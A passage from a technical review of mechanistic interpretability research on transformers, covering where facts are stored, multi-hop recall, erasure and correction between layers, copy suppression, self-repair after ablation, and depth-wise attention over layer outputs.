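They also multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding, as if it had come out of the last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these were words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, not counting common words. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

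For the last step, the researchers applied the same method to what each layer added at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers, so heads are the main route but not the only one. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't just passing on a token that already stood out. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the heads subject vectors from early layers.

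### MLP layers as key-value memories

To see why researchers view an MLP layer as a key-value memory, we can write its output as a sum over its neurons, with $f$ as the layer's nonlinear function:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{n} f(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n.$$

Each neuron $n$ has a key $k_n$, which it compares with the stream, and a value $v_n$, which it adds in proportion to the match. If $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, a neuron with a match of 3 adds $3v_n$ and one with a match of −1 adds nothing. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li et al., 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes earlier findings that individual keys respond to recognisable patterns in text and individual values make particular output tokens more likely.

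The formula resembles attention, but the two stores differ in several ways.

| | MLP layer | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the keys and values | Training | The current text |
| Number of entries | Fixed, typically $4d$ per layer | One per token for each head |
| Weighting of the matches | Each neuron separately, so all can be near zero | Softmax, so the weights sum to 1 |
| What a lookup retrieves | The same associations at every position | Vectors from the current and earlier positions |

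Jia and colleagues compare the parameters to long-term memory and the cache to short-term memory.

In the simplest case, one number could store a fact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a weight that connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" feature in the layer's output. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduces a method for changing many facts at once, spreads a fact over many neurons instead. It treats the activity of all the neurons as a single key $k_i$ for subject $i$, and the second matrix of the layer as the solution to

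$$W_0 = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert W k_i - m_i \rVert^2,$$

where $m_i$ encodes what the model has memorised about the subject. An edit then adds new pairs while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. That training leaves the matrix at this optimum is an assumption of the method, which makes the calculation possible.

### Facts in the matrices of attention heads

Any matrix that maps one vector to another can store associations, including the matrices of a head. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write such a matrix as a sum of outer products:

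$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

Here $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ is an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between them. If different vectors are nearly perpendicular, then $v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$. $W$ holds associations the model learned in training, whereas linear attention builds a similar matrix from the current text.

A head's OV matrix could store "Eiffel Tower → Paris" in this way. If other stored subjects have input vectors that overlap with the Eiffel Tower's, their answers also get part of the score. This is the same crosstalk that occurs in linear attention.

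Ordinary training can produce this structure. Bietti and colleagues consider a single matrix between fixed embeddings and a fixed unembedding. If $w_E(z)$ is the embedding of input token $z$ and $w_U(k)$ the output vector of token $k$, the gradient of the prediction error is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\Big],$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability and $p$ the true one. Training moves against the gradient. When the model gives "Paris" too little probability after "Eiffel", a step therefore adds some of the outer product that links the two, and when it gives too much, a step subtracts some.

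Bietti and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of characters. Some character pairs were general, following the statistics of Shakespeare's plays, while others were specific to each sequence. The transformers learned the general pairs first and then formed an induction head for the specific ones. In the simplified model they analysed, the researchers expected the linear layer after attention to hold the general pairs. Their work supports the view that attention matrices store learned associations, but it doesn't test whether heads in large models hold facts about the world.

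Geva and colleagues looked for such facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J by turning each head's OV matrix into a table of token pairs, as Elhage and colleagues had done for one-layer models. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these associations involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them. The calculation is approximate because, when the model runs, a head reads the enriched vector at the subject rather than a bare embedding.

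If the stream contains a subject $u_s$ and a relation $u_r$, a linear matrix returns $Wu_s + Wu_r$, so it also can't respond to the combination of the two. Addition is sometimes enough. When the question is which city the Eiffel Tower is in, "Paris" gets one point as an attribute of the tower and another as a city, while "iron" and "Rome" get one each. But suppose Ann's teacher is Bob and her doctor is Carl, while Dan's teacher is Carl and his doctor is Bob. Adding scores from the person and the relation can't give all four correct answers, though a nonlinear MLP layer can.

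In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that attention and MLP layers can share the storage of facts. In their artificial task, a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the matching answer. It can reach perfect accuracy if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, provided some minimum sizes are met. Their proof assumes that different relations never share an answer, which rules out cases like Ann and Dan.

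They also show that a $d \times d$ matrix can store close to $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, even though only $d$ input vectors can be mutually perpendicular. This works because the right answer only has to score higher than every other token, so the model doesn't need to reproduce the stored vector exactly.

Later theory shows that the subject's own embedding can also store the facts. In a construction from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), it contains all the answers about the subject, and either an MLP layer or a set of heads, one for each relation, selects the right one. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can learn to use an MLP layer that researchers built by hand to store facts. The successful set-up included fixing the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity, which kept them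 from storing the facts. All these results show what a transformer could do, so finding out where a trained model keeps its facts takes experiments on that model.

### Tests on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding, restored one layer's output at the subject's last token and measured how far the answer's probability recovered. Restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

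Their other tests complicate this result. In one test, they restored the subject's vector but left the output of the most influential layers corrupted. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this removed 84% of the recovery when those layers were MLP layers, but only 8% when they were attention layers. In another test, they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. This again pointed to attention in Qwen, but also did so in Llama-3.2-3B, and gave inconsistent results in one DeepSeek model.

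Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. Another explanation for their results is that a name like "Eiffel Tower" takes up several tokens, and only attention can combine them at the last one. Without early attention, an MLP layer might not receive enough information to identify the subject, even if it stored all the facts about it.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the first step more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They first froze the subject's vector at some layer, so all later layers received the same version. On average, the model still answered correctly when they froze it after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Later heads could still read the frozen vector, so the answer need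 not have reached the last position by then.

They then searched for the layers that the subject's vector had to pass through. In the other layers, they replaced it with the vector for a different subject, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Cases that skipped at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
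| Cases with a different set of layers that also worked | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of that other set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Several layers, not necessarily adjacent, thus contribute to recalling one fact. This may explain why editing a fact sometimes works best at a layer other than the one where researchers locate it. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". But the alternative sets of layers show only what the layers can do under intervention, and the researchers don't know whether the model uses these sets in normal runs.

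The results also make the boundary between enriching the subject and extracting the answer less clear. When the later layers received the finished subject vector but all earlier layers received the wrong subject, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later positions must therefore often read the subject's vector before it is finished, too. The 2023 account still broadly fits, since the subject's vector changes over several early layers and later positions read from it, but the steps overlap and vary between models.

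### When one fact depends on another

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers find the answer.

The order of the layers can make this fail. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 to 15 store the fact of Lennon's marriage, but the model identifies Lennon only at layer 20. By then, the vector has already passed the layers that hold the fact. Putting a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one improves performance on such questions, which supports this explanation.

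*Back Attention* (2025) reports a similar pattern and measures which layers are involved. On questions that need one fact, the model retrieved features of an entity in layers 7 to 20 and combined them with the relation in layers 20 to 31. When the model failed two-step questions, the features of the bridge entity arrived at layer 28, so only layers 28 to 31 could use them. The model then tended to answer with the bridge entity, which in this example would be "John Lennon".

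In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that need up to four facts. The models often failed the full question even when they could answer each step separately. The table gives the share they answered correctly, calculated from the study's counts.

| Facts needed | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

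Liu and colleagues also inserted vectors from these runs into another prompt to see which names the model would produce. With two facts, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. With four facts in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity was at the subject (layer 5.6). This conflicts with the idea that the model works through the facts strictly one step per stage. Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many candidates at once and deeper heads select among them.

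An early readable answer could also be a guess based on the wording of the question, since a question ending in "capital" makes capitals likely whatever the subject. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified model goes through a training stage in which its answers depend only on the relation. Corrupting the early vectors near the last position strongly affected GPT-J but had a much weaker effect on Llama 3, so Llama 3, the more capable model, seems to rely less on such guesses.

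Looking up the second fact too late can't be the only problem. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the facts were in the prompt, where heads in every layer could attend to them. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which three other people were born in the same years and asked when one of those others was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Larger models can chain steps in one pass, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the arithmetic example. Writing down "John Lennon" first would also help, because the name would then pass through all the layers again.

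### Reading a head's output as words

Much of this evidence depends on the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and reads off the top tokens. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) applied it to individual heads in GPT-2 medium. On 100 factual prompts, they compared a head's top 50 tokens with the top 50 from its attention layer's output, the residual stream after the whole block, and the model's final output.

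A head's result $r_i$ had no meaningful overlap with any of them before multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$. After multiplication, the overlap was clear and generally grew with depth. A head's values can therefore be read as words only after $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. In each layer, only the few heads with the largest outputs shared much vocabulary with the layer as a whole.

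On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention layer raised the reading for "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. Neither of its two largest heads had "Tokyo" as its top token. One read as "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other as "cities". Their sum favoured "Tokyo", much as two partial scores pick out "Paris" in the earlier example. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other work that also found several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer.

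The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. Geva and colleagues warn that this assumption is least accurate in early layers. The logit lens also treats each head's output as a contribution to the next word, but a later head may use that output instead. In an induction circuit, the early head writes that the previous token was "Aunt", which a later head uses to find "Sally". Reading the early head's output as a prediction of "Aunt" would be a mistake. Even when the reading is correct, a later component may erase what the head wrote before it affects the final prediction.

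## How do later layers remove or correct what earlier layers wrote?

To remove something from the residual stream, a later component has to add the negative of what was written. The delta rule builds this kind of overwriting into a model, but standard transformers don't require it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some MLP neurons and attention heads learn to do it anyway, which would free space for later layers. They called this role "memory management".

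The idea came from hints in the parameters. Some neurons have a key and a value that point in nearly opposite directions, so they add roughly the negative of what they detect. Suppose a neuron's key is $(1, 0)$, its value is $(-1, 0)$, and the stream contains $(3, 5)$. The dot product of the key and the stream is 3, so the neuron adds $(-3, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 5)$. Some attention heads could do the same, because they attend mainly to the current position and their OV matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so it reverses certain directions. Elhage and colleagues added that such components might delete information only in some cases. Such deletion could serve another purpose, such as discarding a wrong guess.

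### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They define erasure as a sequence of three steps: a component writes a vector, later components use it, and another component then reads the vector and writes out its negative. To measure how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$, they use the projection ratio:

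$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose the stream is $(4, -3)$ and a head adds $b = (3, 4)$. The stream becomes $(7, 1)$, and its projection ratio with $b$ is $25/25 = 1$, so the head's output is fully present. If a later component adds $(-2.7, -3.6)$, the stream becomes $(4.3, -2.6)$ and the ratio drops to 0.1. The later component's own output has a ratio of −0.9, so it removed 90% of $b$.

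The researchers tracked the output of every component through the model on 300 random samples of its training data. The output of one head in the first layer (layer 0) remained almost fully present through layer 1, then nearly disappeared at the attention layer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, together removing 90.7% of the early head's output in the median case and between 70% and 113% in the middle half of cases.

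These heads might have written in that direction regardless of what the early head did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values. With it removed, the projection ratio after the attention layer was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. Most of the erasure therefore happens because the six heads read the early head's output through V-composition and reverse it. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components also contribute.

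The experiments cover the writing and the removal but not the step in between, so they don't show what layer 1 uses the vector for, if anything. They also cover only one head in one small model.

### Why erasure misleads direct logit attribution

The logits are a sum of terms from the model's components, and direct logit attribution treats each term as the amount by which its component raised or lowered each token's logit. The full sum is correct because it includes the components that erase what earlier ones wrote, but one component's term can mislead when read alone because it leaves out that erasure.

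Suppose a vector added to the stream changes the logit of "bottom" minus the logit of "top" by its dot product with $(0.4, 0.2)$. The head that wrote $(3, 4)$ then has an attribution of 2 logits in favour of "bottom", and the later component that added $(-2.7, -3.6)$ has an attribution of −1.8. The head's attribution is ten times the 0.2 logits that remain after the later component removes most of what the head wrote.

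Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern in GELU-4L. At every position of 30 texts, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much the early head and the erasing heads each favoured one token over the other. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the early head. The two sets of results had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

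The researchers also looked for prompts where the attribution would be most misleading. For one of these, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits. Direct logit attribution suggests that the early head contributed to this prediction. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts, its attribution hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" regardless of the input, so it can't have derived the answer from the prompt. By contrast, when they did the same to the head with the highest attribution on each of their four test prompts, the attributions changed greatly.

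The researchers found "bottom" by searching for tokens that line up with the early head's output, so it is a deliberately extreme example. The test shows only that the head's output does not depend on the prompt. The negative correlation is the evidence that later heads cancel that output.

### Correction between adjacent layers

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for removal in much larger models. They calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's total output (attention plus MLP) and that of every other layer at the same position. If layers only added new content or reinforced existing content, these values should be near zero or positive.

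In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training method that randomly sets some outputs to zero, may explain the difference.

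A cosine of −0.2 is small, but much larger in magnitude than chance would produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real layer outputs cluster in fewer directions, so the researchers also compared adjacent layers on different tokens, which gave a standard deviation of 0.033. The observed average is about six times that.

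The cosine is related to the projection ratio. If $c_i$ is the output of layer $i$, then

$$\text{PR}(c_{i+1}, c_i) = \cos(c_{i+1}, c_i)\,\frac{\lVert c_{i+1} \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert}.$$

For two outputs of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the next layer removes a net 20% of the previous layer's output, much less than the 91% in the four-layer model. Because this is a net figure, the next layer could still be removing the output completely in some directions while reinforcing it in others.

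The models learn this behavior during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it.

Consecutive layers could write opposite outputs because both respond to the same earlier content. To test whether layer $i+1$ responds directly to layer $i$'s output, $c_i$, Patrawala and colleagues added $\alpha c_i$ to the input of layer $i+1$. They varied $\alpha$ from −1, which removes layer $i$'s output, to 1, which doubles it. The opposition grew almost linearly with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$, the cosine between the two layers' outputs could even become positive, especially in early layers, meaning that layer $i+1$ added back some of what had been removed. This is good evidence that the next layer responds to what the previous layer wrote, although setting $\alpha$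 to −1 puts the model in a state it may never encounter on real text.

**Which directions the next layer removes.** For a small change $\Delta$ in a layer's input, the change in its output is approximately $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a matrix of derivatives. The researchers used its symmetric part,

$$\bar{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top),$$

because $\Delta^\top \bar{J} \Delta$ is negative exactly when the layer's response opposes the change. If $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\bar{J}$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the amount of it left in the stream after the layer is $1 + \mu$ times the original amount.

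| Eigenvalue $\mu$ | Amount left of a change of size 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Complete removal |
| −0.2 | 1.6 | Partial removal |
| 0 | 2 | None |
| 0.5 | 3 | Reinforcement |

In pairs of layers with correction, the next layer seems to cancel some directions in the previous layer's output completely while strengthening others. The researchers looked at the eigenvalues for the 50 strongest directions in that output. In pairs with correction, these had a large peak near −1 and another near 0.5. If the next layer shrank everything equally, they should instead cluster at one moderately negative value. In pairs without correction, there was a single peak at 0. However, these 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output, and the matrix describes responses to small changes.

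Separating the attention and MLP outputs shows that MLP layers do most of the correction. An MLP layer's output tends to oppose both the previous MLP layer's output and the attention output just before it. Attention outputs tend to reinforce each other, although they also oppose the MLP output of the previous layer. In GELU-4L, however, attention heads did the erasing that Janiak and colleagues measured.

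Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. They call this "propose and reject". In the number "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last group of digits, and the next layer might remove the two that don't fit.

They didn't test this idea or identify what the cancelled directions mean, but some of their observations fit the idea. Corrections were more frequent at numbers, punctuation and line breaks, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, than at words such as "sustainability". They also became more frequent as the text before the token got longer, by about one extra correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of context. These patterns show only that correction is related to context, not that what the next layer removes is wrong.

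### Copy suppression

There is one well-studied head for which researchers do know what it removes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love" again and write this prediction into the stream at "and".
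2. The head's query picks up the prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The second step is Q-composition, and the third is the reverse of what an induction head does with the token it finds.

The head's parameters support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The researchers also tested which tokens the head attends to, using each token's unembedding direction as a query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the matching token got the highest attention score.

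They then removed everything else the head does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions from normal using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence in this test and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution by its average, the share of its effect that copy suppression explains is

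$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769.$$

This account is unusually complete for a single head. It describes the head's behavior on ordinary web text, not just on one task, but it doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

The erasing heads in GELU-4L reversed the output of a particular early head. The copy suppression head instead responds to a prediction, whichever components produced it, and can suppress only tokens that already appear in the text.

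### Self-repair

If a later component opposes an earlier one, switching off the earlier one should also reduce the opposition, so the output changes less than the earlier component's own contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair, and it first puzzled them in ablation experiments.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model processes factual prompts. In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the token that the intact model had ranked first. Several later MLP layers, which normally lowered that token's logit, lowered it less. The researchers suggested that these MLP layers perform erasure. The model was trained without dropout, so it can't have learned this compensation simply by coping with missing components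 during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as its direct logit attribution for the correct next token, and then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change after ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

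When a head is removed, later layers partly make up for the loss, and one of the two identified sources of this repair is erasure that stops when its target disappears. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7 because of it, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the last MLP layer, the neurons that repaired most had often been lowering the correct logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested, though the neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

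The other source is the final normalisation step. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

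With a correct logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss without any other head or neuron changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this figure rough.

Copy suppression also helps explain how later heads compensate when earlier ones are switched off. McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went out, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Three heads called name movers copy the right name. When the researchers switched them off, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two copy suppression heads accounted for 39% of that recovery, because they had less to suppress once the name movers were no longer promoting "John".

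Most of the rest came from backup heads, which copy names themselves, so copy suppression isn't the only mechanism. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the name, so removing that output makes them attend more. Removing the unembedding direction of "John" from what the backup heads received hardly changed the effect, so they must respond to some other signal from the name movers.

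### Counterweights in the intact model

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent repair after ablation has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely for such a noisy phenomenon. According to Ahmad et al., some later components always respond to the earlier signal in the same way, and nothing in the model reacts to damage. Ablation makes this response look like repair because it changes the signal all at once.

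To test this, they varied the signal gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart with a different final fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's activity to different levels, or doses, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the activity has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two.

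At each dose, they measured how much a later direction $r$, such as the output of a single neuron, supports the correct verdict. They did this by replacing its activity with its value on the opposite statement and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. According to their hypothesis, this contribution lies on a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

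They call the direction a counterweight if the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. For example, a counterweight could have $\text{own}_r = -0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ (invented numbers).

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | Half the signal | −1.25 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed signal | 1.0 |

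The full set of doses shows that the component already opposes the core in the normal state and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Comparing only the normal state with the no-signal state would make this drop in opposition look like 1.5 logits of "repair".

The researchers tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the median error was 9% of a direction's range. These results don't match a component that switches on only after damage, because its response would stay flat at first and then rise. Directions that read more strongly from the core's output direction also tended to have steeper slopes, so the slopes have a basis in the parameters.

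The same method worked on the name task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The almost linear response in Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiment is consistent with this, although it concerns whole layers rather than individual heads.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that the response exists before any ablation. Describing all self-repair as opposition that goes away is less accurate, because the backup heads in the name task contributed little in the intact model and actively favoured the right name after the ablation. A linear relationship can also describe this. For instance, $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ give a contribution of 0 in the intact model and 1 without the signal. In that case, the heads were already sensitive to the earlier signal but weren't producing any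 opposing output.

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that the parameters linked to words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not apply to other components. Apart from the name task, they tested only true/false verdicts at a single answer position. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two estimates use different measures and interventions. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text often shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on the opposite statement does not necessarily do so.

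### Three possible purposes

None of this explains why training produces components that oppose one another. These components could free space, suppress wrong guesses or keep the model from becoming too confident. Each explanation leads to different predictions about what the model removes and when.

| Purpose | What removal should look like | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing space | It follows use by other layers, and later layers write new content in the cleared directions | Otherwise identical models with wider residual streams erase less |
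| Rejecting wrong guesses | It affects wrong candidates more than right ones | Blocking the removal of a particular feature leads to the error that feature would suggest |
| Calibrating confidence | It grows with the model's confidence, even when the prediction is right | Blocking it makes probabilities too extreme but mostly leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged |

Erasure in GELU-4L fits the idea of freeing space fairly well. The early head's output lasts through a whole layer before it disappears, and this happens consistently across texts. But Janiak and colleagues didn't test whether later layers use the freed directions. The correction in larger models fits this idea less well. As Patrawala and colleagues point out, content that the next layer erases can be useful to only one layer, and a model short of space could just as well erase it several layers later.

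In many cases where copy suppression helps, it does so by suppressing a wrong guess. In a text about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, GPT-2 small tended to predict "Adobe" again where the next word was "passwords", and the head suppressed the repetition. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions that the head affected most and sampled cases where it improved the prediction. In 80% of the sampled cases, the head was suppressing a wrong guess.

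But these components also oppose correct answers. In the name task, the copy suppression heads lower the logit of the right name, though not enough to change the model's first choice. Ahmad and colleagues used only pairs of statements that the model had judged correctly, so their counterweights also opposed correct verdicts. Calibration would explain this, because when a model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, raising it further barely reduces the loss, while giving a wrong token that probability greatly increases it. McDougall and colleagues found that their head spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas most other heads do the opposite.

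That effect on confidence could also be a side effect of suppressing repetition, since a head that makes every predicted repetition less likely will sometimes suppress a correct one. To separate the two explanations, McDougall and colleagues propose looking at saved versions of a model from different stages of training. If suppression heads appear just as other heads start to copy, that would support the explanation that they suppress naive copying. If a new head helps mainly where the model was almost certain of a wrong token, that would support calibration.

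Some of the opposition may be a side effect of normalisation, which removes the overall size of the residual stream from each layer's input. A layer might therefore write too much, and the next layer might trim the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the correction targets particular directions and also occurs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which apply normalisation differently. They suggest changing the architecture so that layers correct each other less. If the changed model predicted text better, that would suggest the correction works around a limit of the current design.

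## Can a layer look up what one particular earlier layer wrote?

A layer in an ordinary transformer can't directly look up what one particular earlier layer wrote. It receives the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. If layer 3 wrote $(2, 0)$ and layer 7 wrote $(1, 0)$, layer 10 receives $(3, 0)$ and can't recover the two outputs from it. Layer 10 can read layer 3's output separately only if layer 3 writes in directions that other layers don't write to. If a layer in between has erased that output, layer 10 can't read it at all.

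Several designs from 2026 keep the outputs of earlier layers separate so that later layers can select among them. Comparing these designs with ordinary transformers gives some idea of what a model loses by adding those outputs together.

### Dilution in a growing sum

Each layer's output makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as more layers add to it. Suppose every layer writes a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The sum has length 2 after 4 layers and length 10 after 100. If we rescale the stream to length 1, as normalisation roughly does, a single output has length 0.5 after 4 layers and 0.1 after 100.

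In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI calls this dilution. According to the team, the stream's length grows in proportion to the number of layers. That is faster than in the example, and it happens when the layers' outputs partly point the same way. In an ordinary model the team trained for comparison, the outputs grew larger with depth, apparently because smaller ones would have had little influence on the stream.

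Direct connections between distant layers are an older idea. DenseNet, an image network from 2017, gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers side by side. DenseFormer (2024) lets each transformer layer add up earlier outputs, weighted by its own learned coefficients, which stay fixed after training. Hyper-connections maintain several parallel residual streams, with learned rules for mixing them.

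### Attention over depth

The Kimi Team's design, AttnRes, replaces the sum with a softmax-weighted average. Counting attention layers and MLP layers separately, let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$. The input to layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{w_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{w_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_j)}}.$$

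The query $w_l$ is a learned vector. "Norm" divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a layer doesn't get more weight just because its output is large. Each output serves as both key and value. The depth weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ vary from token to token because the outputs do, even though the query is the same for every token.

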